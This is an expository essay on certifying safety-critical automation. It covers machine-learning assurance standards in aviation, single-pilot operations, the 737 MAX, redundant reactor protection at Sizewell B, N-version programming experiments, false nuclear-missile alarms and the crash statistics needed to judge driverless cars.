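The data must also be complete, accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the domain. This can take many images. If six conditions matter and each has five ranges, there are 15,625 combinations, and 50 images of each would make about 780,000. A reviewer can then check the data against the domain. If the domain includes snow-covered runways, for example, the reviewer can ask whether the images include snowploughs. This check still depends on someone having listed snow as a condition.

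The developers divide the images into three sets. They train the network on the first, use the second to compare versions and adjust settings, and keep the third for the final test. They also record how they collected the data and ran the training, so that an investigator can trace a model back to its training images.

To verify the trained model, they measure its performance on the third set and look for unintended behaviour. EASA has published parallel guidance that also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs. One simple limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a model makes errors on a share $\hat{e}$ of $n$ independent test images, its true error rate $e$ satisfies, with 95% confidence,

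$$e \le \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 100,000 images, the second term is about 0.004, so a model that missed 1% of vehicles in the test would miss at most 1.4% in service. This holds only if the test images are independent and resemble those in service. Successive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so 100,000 of them might amount to a single test.

The last step is implementation. Developers usually train a network on powerful graphics processors, but the aircraft's computer is slower and may store each weight with fewer digits. If it stores weights between −1 and 1 in eight bits, it can represent only 256 values, and rounding can shift a weight by about 0.004. The developers must show that the network still performs as it did after training. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that checking the software and hardware separately cannot establish this, so developers have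 to check the network after combining the two.

This life cycle makes the training data open to inspection, roughly as requirements are now. It doesn't restore the link from each requirement to the code that implements it, and the evidence that the detector works is still statistical. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors. These two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the detector finds the required 99% of vehicles, but then the aircraft's designers have to ensure by some other means that missing the remaining 1% causes no harm.

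### What the standard admits

The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management. On aircraft, the highest level it covers is C, for functions whose failure would be "major". The committee excluded Level A and B functions, whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, because it could not agree on guidance for them. A detector that only gives pilots an additional warning might qualify, but one that decides by itself whether to land almost certainly would not.

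The first edition also excludes human factors, meaning how well people can work with the system, and information security, so a component could meet every objective without anyone having considered a deliberate attack. The committee did not approve a security subgroup until July 2025, and a month later the subgroup's gap analysis was still only planned. A second edition is to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

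The standard is late. A first ballot at SAE ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the target to the third quarter. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

### Two regulators

EASA wants general rules in place before it approves many applications. Its scheme sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. EASA (2026) gives the following four levels, here with the runway detector as an illustration:

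| Level | Role of the AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts runway images in the background |
| 1 | Assists a person | Marks a vehicle on the pilot's display |
| 2 | Acts by itself under human oversight | Breaks off the landing while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention in real time | Breaks off the landing with no pilot on board |

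These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A Level 1 system can still be dangerous if pilots act on its advice without checking it.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07. They respond to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements reach aircraft through aviation law. The proposal sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It refers to ED-324, which is still a draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried the standard would not be ready in time for its rulemaking. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual fields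 of aviation.

EASA's guidance already goes further than its proposed rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a draft third issue of its AI concept paper, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules). EASA noted that in some of these applications the human user "may be either remotely present, or not present". For now, it handles early applications through special conditions, accepts no learned components at Level A or B, and does not lower the required level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

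The FAA started from individual projects instead. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, uses existing certification processes where they are adequate and starts with uses where a failure would do little harm. For now, it allows only "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and excludes "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the system's designers.

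The first example is a tool from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed too much computation, much as the ACAS Xu networks were meant to replace a table. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show that the tool met the rules. The tool is at Level D, one below the new standard's ceiling, because it only advises the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this example as proof that existing processes can handle machine learning. But it is an easy case, because the old algorithm can supply the right answer for any test input.

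The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the document focuses more on the development process than on how to evaluate the finished model. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

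The FAA has a good case at the levels now under discussion. In practice, testers can show that a component meets the customary limit for a major failure condition, but not the limit for a catastrophic one. If the rules ever allow Level A functions, the agency will need evidence from the development process, and nobody yet knows how strong that evidence is for a learned component.

AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the two agencies have since agreed to work more closely together, simplify approvals of advanced technologies, and speed up the introduction of automated flight-deck equipment. A manufacturer that had to satisfy two different sets of rules would pay for much of the work twice.

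### One pilot at the controls

Both regulators begin with systems that leave a person in charge, so safety depends partly on how well that person can catch the system's mistakes. Airliners have two pilots, who also catch each other's mistakes. Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA whether one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, and this arrangement would require fewer of them.

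EASA commissioned a study from a consortium led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two simulator experiments. The first, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and the second, in an A350 simulator, examined how a lone pilot handles failures and other abnormal events. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) then covers the events that can occur in cruise, from a change of altitude to a hijacking, and compares each with the same event in a two-pilot cockpit.

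Incapacitation is the most obvious hazard. Pilots are trained to watch each other for signs of illness, and in a 1971 experiment with simulated subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging a minute and a half. Cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who fell ill at a random moment would then wait seven and a half minutes on average. Crew members might also miss subtle signs, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. An automatic monitor could track the pilot's eye movements or require a response at intervals, like the dead man's device in a train. The researchers found no single instrument that detects every form of incapacitation. The manufacturers said their aircraft would have monitors but gave no details, so nobody could assess the monitors.

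Pilots in the survey mentioned fatigue more often than any other form of impairment, and many had fallen asleep at the controls or seen a colleague do so. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Under present rules, one of two pilots may nap for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to recover, whereas the proposed solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes. Research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and in an emergency the second pilot might have to help well before that. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask within the 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness a person has at that altitude.

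The third hazard is the loss of cross-checking. In the A350 experiment, a lone pilot facing a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The mistake was noticed only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Rutten and colleagues think an aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but certainly not all of them with current technology.

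Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a solo period had just ended, so this result did not count against the idea. But the fire began when the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit, so the experiment did not test the most dangerous moment. The A320 experiment also had few participants.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that one pilot is less safe, and EASA reached it partly because the manufacturers were silent about their monitors. But safety rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants the change. EASA will now concentrate on new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and any later move to fewer pilots would depend on experience with that technology. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots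 and has an interest in keeping two-pilot crews, told FLYER that the idea had stalled.

### Pilots as a backup for automation

A person who mostly watches a machine makes a poor backup for it, for reasons Lisanne Bainbridge set out in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper based largely on industrial process control. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. In practice, these are watching the system and taking over when it fails.

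People are bad at both tasks. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. Operators of process plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that picture, but a pilot just woken by an alarm doesn't have that time. Automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and hand over control only when it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

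Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX relied on a mistaken assumption about pilots. The aircraft's MCAS software, which contained no machine learning, could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that if MCAS did this by mistake, the pilots would recognise and counter it within about four seconds. It therefore graded such a malfunction in normal flight as "major". As a result, the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic did not apply, and MCAS could act on data from one sensor.

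Boeing had evidence that the assumption was unsafe. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test and had described the result as catastrophic. US accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other effects of a failed sensor. In both accidents, the pilots' control column shook to warn of a stall, and their instruments showed conflicting speeds and altitudes. MCAS also activated repeatedly, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manual.

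A second pilot does not guarantee safety either, since both aircraft that crashed had two. The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a third pilot in the cockpit, and that crew eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once per event, and never to push the nose down harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

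The same mistake could undermine the new rules for machine learning. The assurance level of a learned component depends on how bad its failure would be, which often depends on whether the pilot would notice in time. The worst failure grade the draft standard allows is "Major". If an applicant overestimates the pilot, a component with potentially catastrophic failures could be graded "Major" or lower and accepted. The first edition does not cover human factors, so the assumption about the pilot would need to be checked elsewhere, ideally by testing ordinary pilots in a simulator with all the alarms that a real failure would set off.

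### The case for more automation

Pilots also fail in ways that automation could prevent. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after take-off from Cyprus. Its pilots misread the warnings and lost consciousness, and the autopilot flew on until the fuel ran out and the aircraft crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board. Having a second pilot did not help because the lack of oxygen was a common-cause failure that disabled both. Airbus's accident statistics show fewer fatal losses of control in jets whose computers prevent extreme manoeuvres than in the previous generation. Airbus sells these jets, and they are newer in other ways, but it is plausible that the computers reduce such accidents.

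Emergency autoland is designed to land an aircraft when the pilot cannot fly. The FAA first certified Garmin's version in 2020, for a small propeller aircraft. A passenger can activate the system by pressing a button, or it can activate itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on runway length, wind, weather, terrain and fuel, then announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engine.

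Its first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system activated automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver. It broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, but according to the operator, the two pilots on board had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. They chose to leave the system on because they faced mountains, icing and an unexplained loss of pressure.

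Garmin's autoland almost certainly does not use machine learning. Garmin describes it as calculations on data from satellite navigation, terrain maps and weather reports, and the FAA certified it before the agency had agreed on any way to approve a neural network. Autoland shows how much designers can automate with conventional software when they can specify the task, as they can for a landing at a mapped runway with good satellite navigation.

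It also has an easier safety case than a system that would replace the second pilot. If the only pilot collapses and no passenger can fly the aircraft, it will almost certainly crash. A system that fails on one landing in 20 would still save nearly everyone, and testers can demonstrate that rate with 60 faultless landings. The main danger is that it might take over when nothing is wrong, so pilots can switch it off. A replacement for the second pilot would affect every flight, including the great majority that are already safe, and would have to match everything that pilot does.

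Machine learning could help in both roles. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system, was one of the ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. It helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, so it might catch a mistake like choosing the wrong diversion airport. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still decides. In 2020, Airbus completed a project in which an A350 landed automatically with the help of cameras and image recognition. Such a system could be useful where satellite signals are jammed or ground equipment is missing. But an airliner that relied on it to land could crash if the network's estimate of the runway's position was wrong, so it would be a Level A function, two levels above what the draft standard allows.

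## Independent checks in reactor protection and missile warning

A second pilot, computer or sensor makes a system safer only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Nuclear engineers have studied this requirement closely because a reactor often has a second protection system in case the first fails to shut it down. In missile warning, officers make the last check by deciding whether to trust a computer's attack warning. The computers in the cases below ran ordinary software, but nuclear regulators and governments are now considering what AI should be allowed to do in both fields.

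### Two protection systems at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on England's east coast, has generated electricity since 1995. It has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes how each system uses four channels to check plant measurements against set limits, and acts when two of the four agree that a measurement is outside its limits. The primary system runs on software. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) gives the length of its program as about 100,000 lines. The program is that long partly because it also tests the system's own hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults.

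Accounts differ on how reliable the software had to be. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), successor to the inspectorate that licensed the plant, gives the claim for the primary system alone as $10^{-4}$ failures per demand. Littlewood, who was involved in the assessment in the early 1990s, and Rushby give the requirement as $10^{-3}$. Most likely, the operator, Nuclear Electric, first claimed $10^{-4}$ and settled for $10^{-3}$ during licensing. By the $3/T$ rule, that change cuts the number of failure-free test demands required from 30,000 to 3,000.

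The inspectorate could not derive either figure from the quality of the developers' work, because good practice does not show how often software will fail. A minister told Parliament that the inspectorate would not allow the software to operate without an acceptable safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). *Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992) explains the "special case procedure" that the inspectors developed for software-based protection. British regulators still ask for two kinds of evidence, which *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) calls production excellence and independent confidence building. Production excellence means the developers show that they specified, built and checked the software well, while independent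 confidence building means other people examine the finished product. At Sizewell B, this independent examination included a "rigorous retrospective static analysis", which examined the code without running it.

The secondary system uses hard-wired magnetic logic and no software. It covers only the more frequent faults, which need a second system much more than rare ones do. If the primary system fails on one demand in 10,000, a fault that occurs once a year would defeat it about once in 10,000 years, while a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years would defeat it only about once in 100 million years. According to ONR, the claim for both systems together was $10^{-7}$ for the most frequent faults, which implies that the secondary system would catch all but one in a thousand of the primary's failures. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*,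 report that these claims were limited by the rate assigned to common-cause failures, not by the rate of random failures.

### Claim limits

A claim limit is the lowest failure probability that a regulator will accept in a safety case, whatever the applicant calculates. ONR's general safety principles set the limit for a simple redundant system at about one failure in 100,000 demands, and expect a worse figure if the system is complex or new. For computer-based safety systems, British guidance has set the limit at one failure in 10,000 demands. An earlier version assumed about one failure in ten demands for complex technology and required applicants to justify anything better. ONR's current guide, issued in December 2023, says that the integrity a system needs depends on the scale of the hazard and on whether other independent systems do the same job.

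These limits are judgments, and Littlewood and Strigini reject fixed ceilings, but a limit stops designers from reaching any target they like by multiplying small probabilities. When EDF and Areva proposed their EPR reactor for Britain, they claimed $10^{-9}$ failures per demand for two computer-based systems together. The regulator pointed out that this was 100 times better than the claim for Sizewell B, whose second system had no software. ONR accepted the design after the companies lowered their claims and added a non-computerised safety system.

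Later designs follow the same pattern. In Rolls-Royce's proposed small modular reactor, the hard-wired system is in the highest safety class and the main reactor protection system is one class lower. In July 2024, ONR found that this arrangement had strong potential to make the two systems independent.

The policy has drawbacks. *Nuclear regulations in transition* (Bishop, 2025) says that risk-averse regulation can lead to more complex designs, higher costs and delays. Another objection is that computers can be the safer technology. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), by a British advisory group, cites 288 computer-years of operation in Canadian reactors, in which every computer failure made an unnecessary trip more likely. In the conventional parts of the same systems, about one failure in four could have prevented a necessary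 trip. This is good evidence that the computers worked, but 288 computer-years without a dangerous failure are far too few to support a claimed failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per demand.

### What a second channel is worth

Suppose one channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and another on one in 10,000. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}$$

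Now suppose the designers of both channels took the same wrong temperature limit from one report, and this mistake disables both channels on a fraction $c$ of demands. The probability that both fail is then approximately $c + 10^{-7}$.

| Share of the better channel's failures that come from the shared cause | $c$ | Probability that both channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
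| 1% | $10^{-6}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 10% | $10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| All | $10^{-4}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |

A shared cause behind only 1% of the better channel's failures makes the pair 11 times as likely to fail. Improving the channels separately then achieves little. If engineers made the better channel ten times more reliable without removing the shared cause, the result in the second row would fall only from $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ to about $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$.

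Shared causes can easily be this common when the channels run the same software. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) estimates that, in a reactor trip system with four divisions, software in an individual processor fails with a probability of $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$. It puts the probability that the processors in all four divisions fail together at $8.5 \times 10^{-6}$, about 5% of the probability for one processor. If they failed independently, the probability of all four failing would be about $6 \times 10^{-16}$. These estimates come from a model, not from observed failures.

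Two channels can also fail together without sharing any code or data, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that the first channel fails on one in 10 of these and the second on one in 100, and that neither fails on an easy demand. The channels still fail at rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$ over all demands. But both fail on one hard demand in 1,000, which is one in 100,000 of all demands, or 100 times the rate if their failures were independent.

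Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities safely when one channel is extremely simple. They multiply the complex channel's failure rate by the probability that the simple channel contains any fault that could make it fail, rather than by the simple channel's failure rate. The pair never fails if the simple channel has no such fault, and they assume that a flawed one fails whenever the complex channel does. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The 1% is hard to justify. Assessors are also uncertain about both numbers, and if their doubts about the two are connected, they cannot simply multiply their best guesses. Nobody could plausibly claim that a large neural network is perfect, so a learned component could only be the complex channel, as in later proposals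 to pair one with a simple monitor.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming, the practice of writing several versions of a program, dates from the 1970s. Its supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

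Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. Programs from the two universities also failed together. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

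Knight and Leveson's data show a large benefit from using several versions of a program, and they did not conclude that the practice is useless. On average, one program failed on about 700 tests in a million. A randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 in a million, some 50 times fewer than a single program but 36 times more than if their failures had been independent. The average depends heavily on a few programs, so an engineer can't use it to predict how much a particular pair would reduce failures.

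The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and the experiment covered only one task. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the researchers published a reply. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that small differences in how the programmers worked would not greatly reduce shared failures. Cost used to be another obstacle, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. Those versions could still share mistakes, since AI models also make correlated errors.

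### What nuclear regulators have said about AI

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI on 5 September 2024. It sets out high-level principles and states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). The regulators say that developers and operators should start from existing safety and security engineering, and manage an AI system according to the consequences of its failure and how autonomous it is. According to a summary by CNSC, the Canadian regulator, the paper finds that AI's security challenges are comparable to those of conventional software and in some cases greater.

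The regulators also expect benefits from AI, which could analyse large volumes of plant data and do work in places that are dangerous for people. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes them as saying that AI could be "dynamically retrained" as new information arrives. Such retraining would be hard to combine with a safety case, because engineers would have to repeat all the tests each time.

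None of the three regulators appears to have approved a learned component for a reactor safety function since then. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held a workshop that month to prepare for safety reviews of future AI applications, according to its *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, and held another a year later. Operators have started with tasks that do not directly affect the reactor. For example, the operator of Diablo Canyon in California introduced a language-model tool in late 2024 to search plant documents.

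A learned component could still be useful as an additional channel. If it caught nine out of ten of the demands that both existing systems missed, it would reduce the risk tenfold, even though its failure rate would be very poor by nuclear standards. But it would also cause unnecessary trips, and the applicant would have to show that it catches the cases the other systems miss, which are the hardest to test.

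### Three false missile alarms

Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily costs money but is usually safe, so designers let either protection system act alone. Missile warning has no such safe response. Acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and ignoring a real one could mean losing the chance to respond. The United States therefore looks for confirmation from two types of sensor: satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles later. This makes false alarms rarer, but a real attack may go unconfirmed if either type of sensor misses it.

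On 9 November 1979, displays at four American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft left without him. Someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live warning computer. All four centres received their information from that computer, so their agreement was not independent confirmation of an attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

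On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more. Bomber crews started their engines. But NORAD, the American and Canadian command that supplied the warnings, saw no attack on its own screens, and the Pentagon's displays matched neither. The sensors had detected nothing. The same fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a 46-cent chip in a communications computer. To test its connections, the system constantly sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failed chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The chip failed at random, but the design was also at fault, because it used realistic warnings as test messages and did not check them properly for corruption.

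The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite control centre near Moscow, reported a false alarm. He later explained that he did not trust the new system and thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Operators watching the satellite's images could not see a launch. Radar could not have detected missiles that early, so it confirmed his decision only later, when none appeared. The Soviet investigation concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the alarm.

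### How much the officers' record proves

In 1979 and 1980 the officers were right mainly because they could check the sensors without going through the equipment that had failed. A well-designed computer could make the same check, probably faster. These two cases are therefore better evidence for using separate sources of information than for relying on human judgment.

The 1983 case supports human judgment more strongly, because Petrov had to consider what an attack would look like and how far to trust a new system. But his argument about the number of missiles would have failed if the satellites had reported hundreds, as they might have with a different pattern of reflections. He also said he had not been certain, and he was not the last safeguard, since his superiors would still have had to decide what to do with his report.

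Officers without outside evidence can make the opposite mistake. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery also lacked its own full communications equipment, which limited what the crew could learn about nearby aircraft.

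Three correct decisions in three serious alarms are weak evidence of how often officers would be wrong. If the chance of a wrong decision were 63%, officers would still get three in a row right 5% of the time, so with 95% confidence the record rules out only error rates above 63%. A 1980 report by the US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater provides a larger sample of 147 alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. If officers handled all of these correctly, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to about 2%. But most were probably much easier than the three famous ones, and successive alarms with the same cause are not independent tests.

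The sample is also biased, because if an officer's mistake had started a nuclear war, there might be no one left to record it. And because no real attack has occurred, the record contains no evidence of how often officers would dismiss a genuine warning, and an officer who ignored every alarm would also have a perfect score.

### Commitments on human control

The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint commitment that year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia had made no comparable public commitment by then. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in the command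 and control of nuclear weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

These commitments are political, and none includes a way for other countries to verify it. The joint statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could comply while an AI system alone decided which sensor reports its leaders saw. The 2022 commitments also cover the actions that inform that decision, but they do not require that the people involved have a second source of evidence, such as the direct contact with sensor stations that officers used in 1979.

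## Driverless cars in place of human drivers

Driverless taxis have nobody on board who could take over, whereas airlines keep two pilots in the cockpit and several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American service. Its cars use cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and neural networks identify the objects these sensors detect and predict their movements. Remote staff can respond to a car's requests for guidance, but the software does the driving. These taxis are the largest test so far of replacing error-prone people with AI components. Cars crash often enough for researchers to compare the crash rates of the software and human drivers.

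### How often people crash

The US road-safety regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives these totals for 3.29 trillion miles of driving:

| Outcome in 2024 | Total | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 0.012 |
| People injured | 2.42 million | 0.74 |
| Police-reported crashes | 6.18 million | 1.88 |

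Human driving results in one death per 84 million miles. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year would need about 6,200 years to cover that distance. Deaths are numerous because people drive so much. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the rate is about $3.6 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, which would fall in the band for SIL 2 if each death counted as one dangerous failure.

The baseline death rate is also falling. The US government estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, down from 1.19 (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, the estimate is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026).

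An average over all drivers includes some very dangerous ones. In 2024, 30% of traffic deaths occurred in crashes that involved an alcohol-impaired driver, and 29% in crashes that involved speeding. Of the car and light-truck occupants who died and whose seat belt use is known to NHTSA, nearly half were not wearing one. A sober driver who keeps to the speed limit is therefore a harder standard to beat than the average.

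### Why "human error" does not predict what automation prevents

Supporters of driverless cars often say that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. The figure comes from NHTSA studies in which investigators assigned each crash one "critical reason". Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013) explains that this is often the last failure in a chain of events, and that NHTSA did not mean it as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault. If a driver brakes too late on an unlit, icy bend, an investigator may record the late braking as the critical reason, but an automated car might slide off the same bend. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, notes that NHTSA's report on the 94% figure contained the same warning, yet NHTSA's website later presented human error as the cause.

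The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers finance, estimated in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that automation would prevent only about a third of crashes if automated cars drive too much like people. The researchers assumed that automation would eliminate crashes due only to errors of perception (24% of the total) and those with an incapacitated driver (10%), according to AASHTO Journal's *Study: Autonomous Programming Key to Crash Reduction*. The remaining crashes mostly involved errors in prediction, planning or execution, such as driving too fast for the conditions.

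An industry-backed group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected that developers would obviously program their cars to obey the law. Fudzilla reported the group's calculation, based on the study's own figures, that 72% of crashes would be avoidable if speeding and other traffic violations were also counted. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* agreed with the group, but added that engineers could make mistakes too. The two estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how cautious the designers will be. A car that slows to 10 miles an hour whenever a child might step out from behind a van would prevent many crashes, but its passengers might not accept such slow driving.

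Neither estimate can show whether automation is safer, because both start from crashes that people had. Crash files omit the crashes that people avoided, such as when a driver saw a ball roll into the road and braked before the child appeared. They also omit new kinds of crashes that only a machine would cause. Determining which is safer requires comparing the crash rates of automated and human drivers over the same kind of driving.

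### How many miles are enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. They started from the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the $3/T$ rule, with miles in place of hours, showing with 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than people takes this many miles without a death:

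$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The requirement grows as human drivers become safer. At the human death rate for early 2026, it would be 294 million miles without a death.

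It takes much more driving to show that the cars are better than people by a given margin. If $\lambda_H$ is the human rate and $\lambda_A$ the rate for automated cars, the number of miles is approximately

$$n = \lambda_A \left( \frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_H - \lambda_A} \right)^2$$

where the two numbers in the numerator correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a 20% lower death rate this gives 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same fleet. Because the difference between the rates is squared, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a 20% improvement in the injury rate takes only 161 million miles.

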